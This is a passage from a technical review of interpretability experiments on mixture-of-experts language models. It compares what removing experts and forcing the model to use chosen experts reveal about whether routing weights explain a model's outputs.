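In the early and middle layers, the model did almost as well with only its lowest-weighted active expert as with all eight. The largest average increase in loss there was 0.083 nats, equivalent to an 8% fall in the probability of the right token. In the last layer, removing a single expert raised the loss by about as much, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats, equivalent to a 35% fall.

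The effect varied widely around these averages. Even in the last layer, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats at half of the positions. But at one position in twenty, the loss rose by at least 2.63 nats, which divides the probability of the right token by about 14 or more. A few positions like these could also explain why the t-test gave a much smaller p-value than the Wilcoxon test in the comparison of high and low weights. Someone inspecting a particular answer would then mainly need to know whether it contains one of the few tokens where removing a layer's experts raises the loss substantially.

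Engmann and colleagues attribute the small effects in the earlier layers to redundancy. The experts there may duplicate each other, or the whole layer may contribute little that the model needs at a single position. Removing the eighth expert as well would help distinguish these explanations. If that also had almost no effect, the model could do without the layer's experts at that position, whether or not they duplicated each other.

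Engmann and colleagues also argue that methods for deleting experts succeed because experts are so redundant that almost any way of choosing them works. This claim goes beyond what their experiment shows. Lasby and colleagues deleted half of the experts throughout each of several models and found clear differences between the methods. The best method ranked each expert by its weight times the size of its output, averaged over the tokens where it was active. On code generation, this kept two very large models within 2% of their original accuracy. Engmann and colleagues didn't test that product. A ranking that is almost useless at one token could also help when a developer deletes hundreds of experts for all tokens, because small average differences add up.

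Some experts have no substitute. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) cites findings that removing a few "super experts", which create extremely large values inside the network, is catastrophic.

### Knockouts of single experts

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) report much larger effects from removing one expert. They used the small models from their study of arbitrary routing, which have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 tiny experts. Each expert responds to a single direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to it. They compared that vector with the model's word vectors to list the words each expert promotes. One expert's list includes "before", "after" and "prior". They judged that about 15% of the experts had one clear theme.

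One of their prompts was "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Removing the expert with the highest weight in one late layer cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. If "brain" had been the right word, the loss would have risen by the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39 nats. That is about 17 times the average increase from removing the highest-weighted expert in OLMoE's last layer.

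The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ternovtsii and Bilak's knockout for the medical prompt changed the model's predictions more than any other they report, whereas the OLMoE figure is an average over ordinary text, in which large effects are rare. The design of the experts probably matters too, because an expert that can write only one vector is less likely to have a close substitute among a few others.

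Ternovtsii and Bilak removed only the highest-weighted expert in each layer, and never a low-weighted active expert from the same prompt, so their knockouts don't show that the effect rises with the weight. In another test, they blocked the router from choosing a given expert. Blocking an expert associated with time reduced the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking one associated with places reduced the probability of place words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect. But each layer uses at most 12 of its 1,024 experts on a token, so a random expert would be inactive about 99% of the time, and blocking an inactive expert can't change anything.

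These experiments are better evidence about the experts' names than about the weights. They show that an expert's word list can help predict which words will become less likely without it. But the name doesn't help predict the effect when the router doesn't use the expert. Blocking experts associated with numbers and with connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect because the router rarely chose them for the test prompts.

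### Experts that the router underrates

Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Awakening Dormant Experts* that routers systematically give low scores to experts that hold rare facts. In their account, common words dominate the training text, so the router learns to favour experts that handle common patterns. A model may then get a fact wrong even though one of its experts could have supplied it.

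To find such experts, they ran the model on text and selected the tokens that it predicted worst. They then removed one expert at a time, rescaled the other weights, and averaged the rise in loss over the difficult tokens for which the router had chosen that expert. When the model answered new questions, they added a small multiple of this average to each expert's router score. They also moved some of the computation to layers that seemed to matter more for difficult tokens. Together, the changes improved accuracy on three tests of factual knowledge by 3.1% on average, without running more experts in total.

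The improvement suggests that the router's ranking wasn't the best for factual accuracy, but it doesn't show that experts with low weights had decided the original answers. Hu and colleagues measured each expert's importance only on tokens where the router had already chosen it. An expert might be essential for one rare name but useless for another. Some of the gain may also have come from moving computation between layers.

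### Weights over earlier layers

The clearest mismatch between weight and effect comes from a model whose weights apply to stages of computation instead of skills. In this design, called Block Attention Residuals, each layer reads a softmax-weighted mix of the results of earlier groups of layers instead of the usual running total. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested a model of this kind with 28 layers and 600 million parameters.

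In the lookup task, each prompt paired two to four names with values, such as colours or shapes, and the model had to pick one name's value from four options. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part with separate weights. Javadov divided the sources in the mix into four groups and removed one group at a time, rescaling the remaining weights. The effect in the table is the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer over 200 prompts.

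| Source | Weight in attention part | Effect | Weight in feed-forward part | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current block of layers | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Latest finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older finished blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

In the attention part, the weights were a reasonable guide to the effect of removing a source. The two sources with large weights had large effects, though the one with the larger weight had the smaller effect. In the feed-forward part, the input word vectors had less than half the weight of the current block but five times its effect. The latest finished block had a weight of nearly 0.1 in both parts, but removing it made no detectable difference.

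Averaging may account for some of the mismatch. The weight of 0.228 is an average over all the layers, but almost all of the effect of 6.38 comes from the first nine. Those layers have only two to four sources, while the last ones have eight, so the weight on the input word vectors may be well above 0.228 in the first nine layers. Javadov also measured the weights only at the last token of prompts that the model answered correctly. A plot with a separate weight for each layer might have been less misleading than the averages.

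Javadov ran the same tests on an ordinary model adapted to this design without further training. A fixed formula gave the current block an average weight of 0.84, regardless of the input. Removing the current block lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 8.24, while removing any other source lowered it by at most 0.02. The weights therefore identified the most important source even though the selector was untrained. For skill modules too, a match between weights and removal effects would show that the heavily weighted module mattered, but not that the selector had weighted it for its relevance to the request.

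### Compensation by the rest of the network

Removing a module shows what the model can't do without it, which may be less than the module normally does. Engmann and colleagues zeroed each expert's output after the router had chosen, so no other expert in that layer could take its place. But later layers could still respond to the change, and their routers could pick different experts.

Suppose an SQL module in an early layer normally adds 0.8 to the margin in favour of writing a query. Removing the module makes a later router pick an expert it would otherwise have left out, and that expert adds 0.7. The margin falls by only 0.1, so the SQL module seems unimportant, even though it added 0.8 in the ordinary run. If the new expert had instead subtracted 0.7, the margin would have fallen by 1.5, and the test would have exaggerated the module's contribution.

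Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how often such switches occur in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and replaced an active expert with an inactive one in two or three layers at the end of the prompt. They then measured how much the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring alternative changed. In 91.5% of tests on Qwen3.6 and 83.5% on Gemma 4, at least one later layer chose a different set of experts.

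Xu and colleagues then repeated the replacements while forcing the later layers to keep their original experts. The average size of the effect fell to 91.2% of its previous value in Qwen3.6 and 92.8% in Gemma 4, so switching in later layers had made the effects slightly larger on average. But individual results changed considerably. The two versions of a test typically differed by 54% of the average effect in Qwen3.6 and 31% in Gemma 4. Later switching seems to hide a contribution in some cases and exaggerate it in others, which makes a single removal an unreliable basis for explaining a single answer.

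An investigator can run each removal twice, once with later module choices free to change and once with them fixed. The first run shows what would happen without the module. The second comes closer to showing what the module contributed in the original run, although later layers can still adjust their weights and outputs.

The effect of replacing several experts also wasn't simply the sum of the effects of replacing each one. Xu and colleagues looked for the five most influential of 32 combinations for each question. Adding the measured effects of individual replacements identified 69% of these combinations in Qwen3.6 and 77% in Gemma 4. They replaced experts ranked first, fourth or eighth by weight, so their data could also show whether experts with higher weights had larger effects, but the paper doesn't break down the results by rank.

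Compensation can explain why removing a module with a large weight has little effect. The latest finished block in Javadov's model may be an example, since other sources might carry the same information. Compensation can't so easily explain why removing a source with a small weight has a large effect, because if anything it would make that effect look smaller.

### Changes in routing between two prompts

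People might also compare the plots for two prompts and attribute the difference between the answers to the difference in the weights. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) tested this kind of inference in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*. They gave the same model a question with and without a worked example, which changed both the routing and the hidden states that the experts received. If $\alpha_i$ and $x$ are the weights and hidden state without the example, and $\alpha'_i$ and $x'$ are those with it, the change in a layer's output is

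$$\sum_i(\alpha'_i-\alpha_i)f_i(x)+\sum_i\alpha'_i\bigl(f_i(x')-f_i(x)\bigr)$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the weights while keeping the experts' input fixed. The second is the effect of changing that input under the new weights. In seven models, the second was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the first.

Caruzzo and colleagues then added only the first sum to the run without the example, at every layer with experts, in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B. This changed the model's preferred next token at 3.1% to 4.0% of positions, which was 40% to 45% as many as the worked example changed. Random noise of the same size caused 58% to 74% as many changes as the new routing did, so any disturbance of that size would have caused much of the routing's effect. The second sum was far more specific, with effects 5.6 to 80 times those of equally large noise.

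Zeroing an expert also disturbs the hidden state, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the expert's particular capability. Removal tests could use the same control, a random change of equal size, to help separate that damage from the loss of the capability.

Weights can even change substantially with almost no effect on the layer's output. Caruzzo and colleagues found this in Beyonder, a model assembled from four separately fine-tuned versions of one base model. Its weights moved about as much as usual, but this changed the layer's output by only 1.1% to 1.4% of its size, compared with 8.5% to 13.9% in the seven main models, probably because experts derived from the same base model produce similar outputs. Skill modules that start as copies of one network could behave the same way.

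## Forcing the model to use a chosen module

While removal tests show what a model needs, a forcing test lets the experimenter set the weights by hand and see what a chosen module can produce, even on inputs for which the selector would have left it out.

### Fourteen replies to one train request

Madotto and colleagues forced the model to use chosen skills in a dialogue where the user needs a train from London to Cambridge that arrives by 15:30. With its learned weights, the model wrote a sensible query for Monday trains that arrive before 15:30. The researchers then set the weights by hand to patterns of ones and zeros and collected 14 other replies to the same dialogue. The table describes seven of them.

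| Modules with a weight of 1 | Reply |
|---|---|
| Train | Asks what time the user would like to leave |
| Chit-chat | Asks about the user's work |
| BOOK and taxi | Books a taxi that leaves after 1530 |
| BOOK and restaurant | Books a restaurant for 1530 |
| SQL and restaurant | Searches for restaurants whose food is "1530" |
| SQL and hotel | Searches for hotels whose type is "1530" |
| SQL and attraction | Searches for attractions whose name is "departure" |

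Only the weights changed, so they must account for the differences between the replies. The system wrote a command with the right syntax when SQL or BOOK was switched on, but asked a question when only train was. The domain modules also affected which fields appeared in a command. For example, the system didn't use "food", a sensible field for a restaurant search, for hotels or attractions.

The values in those fields are much worse. One reply gives 1530 as a type of food, and the taxi booking uses the arrival deadline as the departure time. Madotto and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the correct meaning of each skill. The replies support this for the form of a command, but they are little evidence of whether the modules can fill it in correctly.

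The dialogue isn't a fair test of content, because the user never mentions food, so there was no right value to find. The system may have copied "1530" from the user's message using the copy mechanism, which all the modules share. A better test would use a dialogue that mentions both Turkish food and a time. If the forced query put "Turkish" in the food field, that would show that the system can match values to fields as well as choose the fields.

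### Weights outside the usual range

Softmax weights sum to 1, so the selector can bring only one weight close to 1 at a time. If the system did not rescale the two weights set to 1 by hand, its decoder used the sum of the SQL and restaurant parameters, which is twice their average.

Doubling a module's parameters can do more than double its output. In the parameter-mixing example, module A has $w=2, v=0$ and module B has $w=0, v=2$. With weights of 0.5 each, the blend has $w=v=1$ and outputs 1. With weights of 1 each, it has $w=v=2$ and outputs 4.

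A decoder's attention over words has a similar problem. It computes each score from two vectors, each produced by its own parameter matrix, so doubling both matrices makes the scores four times as large. Two words with scores of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but scores of 4 and 0 give 0.98 and 0.02. The forced decoder may therefore have put more weight on a single word, such as "1530", than any decoder did in training. Repeating the test with module weights of 0.5 would show whether this affected the results.

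*MoEL* (Lin, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem. It is a chatbot that mixes the outputs of 32 decoders, one for each emotion a user might express. The researchers forced it to use a chosen decoder by putting all the weight on that decoder, which kept the total weight at one. Early in training, they had also often put all the weight on the decoder for the labelled emotion, so the decoders had already been trained to work alone.

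One user said that their husband had lost a job. The chatbot offered congratulations when all the weight was on the "proud" decoder, and sympathy when it was all on the "sad" decoder. The congratulations were a terrible reply, but they are good evidence that the "proud" decoder produces expressions of pride even when they don't fit. They are weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, in which the chatbot mixes several decoders. The highest weight matched the labelled emotion only 38% of the time.

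### Building a path from a concept's own words

Experts in large language models have no names, and each token passes through dozens of layers. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, therefore forced a whole path, with one target expert in each layer. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts and uses eight experts per layer for each token. Their method has four steps:

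1. Choose words that clearly express a concept, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion.
2. Run each word through the model and record the expert with the highest score in every layer.
3. In each layer, make the most common of these experts the target.
4. While the model writes, add a fixed bonus to each target's score before the router picks its eight experts.

The bonus was usually 8, applied in 16 middle layers. The router still chose the other seven experts in each layer. Because softmax uses exponentials, a bonus of 8 multiplies an expert's term by $e^8$, or about 2,981. An expert that would otherwise have received 1% of the weight gets

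$$\frac{0.01\times 2981}{0.01\times 2981+0.99}\approx 97\%$$

Any change this large might disturb the output, so the researchers compared each path with one that gave the same bonus to a randomly chosen expert in each layer. They also built the religion path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones, so an increase in English religion words couldn't come from the model repeating the words used to build the path.

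### A clock-time path in Python code

Athmaram and colleagues first tested the form of the output. In Python code, a colon after a variable's name introduces its type, such as a whole number or a list, while in a clock time it separates hours from minutes. They forced the colon in code onto the path for clock times, this time in 32 layers, and let the model continue.

With the clock-time path, the share of digits in the text rose from the unmodified model's 0.087 to 0.792. With a random path, it fell to 0.018. The clock-time share was therefore 44 times the random-path share and nine times the unmodified model's. The comparison with the random path shows that the disturbance alone didn't create the digits, and the comparison with the unmodified model shows how far the clock-time path changed ordinary behaviour.

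The printed examples contain long strings of digits, such as "040610000061", rather than plausible times. As in the restaurant query, forcing produced output with roughly the right form but the wrong content. The path's capability might be better described as "digits after a colon" than as "clock time".

The total weight can determine whether forcing works. In OLMoE, which doesn't rescale its chosen weights to sum to one, the bonus raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the clock-time path didn't increase the share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues restored the usual total, the path raised the share from 0.04 to 0.28. A forcing test may therefore fail because the experimenter gave the experts an unsuitable total weight, even if the chosen expert has the ability being tested. The hand-set weights in the dialogue system may have the same problem.

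### Religion words that rarely reach the text

To test concepts, Athmaram and colleagues used 60 neutral openings such as "Let me tell you about". The religion path raised the probability of English religion words to 7.1 times its level with a random path. For a second list of religion words, not used to build the path, the ratio was 12.4. But the text barely changed. They give text figures for money, whose path raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level. Money words made up only about 1% of the text, no more than with a random path.

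Athmaram and colleagues think the difference between digits and concepts arises as the model writes. Writing one digit makes another more likely, whereas writing a religion word may not make more religion words likely. They tested the first part of this explanation by forcing the clock-time path for only some tokens. Forcing only the first token raised the share of digits from 0.085 to 0.21, and forcing the first four raised it to 0.60. They didn't run the same test for religion or money.

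A simpler possible explanation is that religion words were too unlikely to appear in the first place. The religion path raised the probability of a religion word from about 0.12% to 0.83% per token. At that rate, only about one in six passages of 20 tokens would contain one, and if the model always wrote its most likely token, these words might never appear. With the same bonus in the same layers, the clock-time path gave its target tokens a probability of 46%, so digits were much more likely to appear at first, whether or not they then reinforced themselves. Forcing the model to begin with a religion word, then letting it continue without further forcing, would help to separate the two explanations.

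### Names that fail the test

Of the nine concepts, only religion and money had paths that clearly raised the probability of their own words. The law path had a weak effect, and the paths for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time didn't reliably raise the probability of theirs. Forcing the model to use the nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by about five and lowered the odds of nature words by a third. The researchers had built this path from the experts the model most often uses for words about nature, so a plot could reasonably label it "nature", but the label would be wrong as a prediction of what the path does when forced.

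Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, found a similar problem when they forced experts out. They had a language model label each sentence of a reasoning model's working as planning, checking, restating and so on, and identified the experts that the router chose more often for each kind. They then suppressed those experts by pushing their scores below all the others. On 100 mathematics problems, suppressing the checking experts made the working 5% longer, even though this would seem the natural way to stop the model rechecking its answers. Suppressing 200 planning experts made it 22% shorter.

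The model still planned without the planning experts. The researchers had it continue from 314 points after it had reached an answer, both with ordinary routing and without those experts. With ordinary routing, its next plan was to finish in 23 cases and to try a new approach in another 23. Without the experts, it was to finish in 68 cases and to try a new approach in 11. The experts affected which plan the model made, which the name "planning" doesn't convey. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng say that associations between experts and behaviours don't establish what an expert controls.

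### Expert identity and expert weight

Forcing the model to use an expert changes which expert it uses and also gives that expert an unusually large weight. In Qwen3, the expert with the highest score normally gets a weight of about 0.42, but the bonus raised the target expert's weight to about 0.96. Athmaram and colleagues tested the two changes separately by forcing either the religion expert or a random expert into each layer's chosen set at a range of weights.

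| Expert and weight | Probability of religion words, relative to the unmodified model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Religion expert, 0.42 | 3.45 | 1.44 to 9.82 |
| Religion expert, 0.125 | 0.95 | 0.49 to 1.81 |

The random expert never raised the probability above its ordinary level. Experts that the model used about as often as the religion expert, or whose outputs were about as large, did not reproduce the full effect. The researchers conclude that the expert's identity determines the direction of the effect and its weight determines the size. Their clock-time results support the point about size. With a bonus of 6, the target expert already ranked first in every forced layer, but raising the bonus to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

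The researchers set the weights in the table before the model rescaled all eight, so the religion expert received about 0.55 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Its effect at a rescaled weight of 0.42 must lie between a clear increase and none. On the second list of religion words, the increase in the first case was 2.91 times, but the interval ran from 0.76 to 5.52, so it could have been due to chance.

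The experiment also forced the religion experts in many layers at once. On average, religion words shared a top expert in a given layer 47% of the time. At that rate, a religion word would match the forced path in only seven or eight of the 16 layers. The forced path therefore combines more of these experts than the model would normally use together.

### Able to produce it, but not necessarily responsible

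A module that can produce an answer when the model is forced to use it may not explain that answer in an ordinary run. In the travel assistant's margin example, giving all the weight to the hotel module produces a margin of 0.5, and giving it all to the SQL module produces 8, so either module alone is enough to produce a query. In the ordinary run, however, only deleting the SQL module's term prevents the query.

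Forcing also exaggerates the SQL module's contribution. The module adds 8 when it has all the weight but only 0.8 in the ordinary run. A large forced effect can therefore come from a module that normally contributes little.

Athmaram and colleagues tested whether the model relies on particular experts in ordinary use. While the model processed prompts with a missing word, they removed one target expert that it had chosen itself, in one layer, and compared the effect with that of removing another expert that wasn't on the path. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the other expert did, but the 95% interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. When the experts were matched for output size, the difference was only 0.09 points. They found no reliable selective drop for clock times either.

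The model may still use the religion path. The researchers forced experts in 16 layers but removed only one expert, from a single layer, and the rest of the network may have compensated. Removing the whole path while the model processes ordinary religious text would match the forcing experiment more closely. Athmaram and colleagues leave open whether the model depends on this routing to handle religion when no experts are forced.

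Ternovtsii and Bilak compare forced and ordinary use more directly in their small models. They blocked experts associated with particular kinds of word, and also steered the routing towards such experts. The table shows how the probability of the relevant words changed on prompts suited to the category.

| Words associated with the expert | Steered towards the expert | Expert blocked |
|---|---|---|
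| Time | +191% | −33.7% |
| Places | +41% | −23.2% |
| Numbers | +63% | 0.0% |
| Connectives, such as "moreover" | +7% | −0.4% |

The numbers expert is the clearest case of an ability the model wasn't using, since only steering had an effect. The time expert passed both tests, which is good evidence that the model was relying on it. Steering isn't perfectly specific, since moving the routing towards one expert also raises the scores of experts with similar routing vectors.

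Removing a module can also provide evidence that its name fits. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with four experts per layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. The first stage of training used 3,055 examples chosen to suit these roles. Removing the logic experts greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social experts slightly raised them. The names didn't fit perfectly, because removing the world experts also lowered performance on some social tasks. Still, these results show what the model needed when it chose its own routes, which forcing it to use the logic experts couldn't have shown.

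### Abilities that the router leaves unused

A model can even fail at something its experts can do. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes that four language models chose with other routes that used the same amount of computation. When a model was confident about a token, its router's preferences were a good guide to which routes worked well. On the uncertain tokens that matter for difficult reasoning, the router's preferences were uninformative, and there were consistently other routes that predicted the right token better.

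Yoon and colleagues trace this to how the router learns. The training loss measures only the result of the route the model took, so it never directly compares that route with the alternatives. An investigator who forced a better route would correctly conclude that its experts can help with the problem, but the original answer came from other experts and may have been wrong for that reason.

An intervention can also work through a connection that carries no information in ordinary runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a very small network. A version with simple numbers has three internal values, $h_1=x$, $h_2=0$ and $h_3=x$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. In ordinary runs, the output depends entirely on $h_3$, because $h_2$ is always zero and $h_1$ is not used in the output.

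Suppose an experimenter runs the network on $x=1$ but copies in one component of its state from a run on $x=3$, the component along the direction in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ increase equally. This adds 1 to each of them, and the output becomes $2\times1+1=3$, just as if the input had been $x=3$. The experimenter might conclude that the network normally uses this direction to carry $x$, but the effect came entirely through $h_2$, which ordinary inputs never activate.

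Forcing a module could have the same effect on later layers, by giving them a combination of values that the model's own routing never produces. The network shows that this is possible, but not that it happened in any of the experiments on experts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that researchers disagree about whether an unused pathway explains one published result of this kind.

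Tanyel and Ayvaz also show why a bigger effect isn't necessarily better evidence. Copying the last internal state before the output from one run to another changes the answer by exactly as much as switching the whole input. But in a small language model reading film reviews, copying just one learned direction of that state changed the answer three times as much. The effects of separate parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have an opposite effect about twice as large as the total. The direction had a large effect because the experimenters copied it without the parts that normally counteract it.

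Forcing one expert to a weight of 0.96 similarly removes most of the influence of the other seven. A more natural test would record all the experts and weights that a model uses on a religious passage and impose them on a neutral passage. Caruzzo and colleagues did something close to this in their experiment with worked examples, where the new routing alone rarely changed the model's most likely next token.
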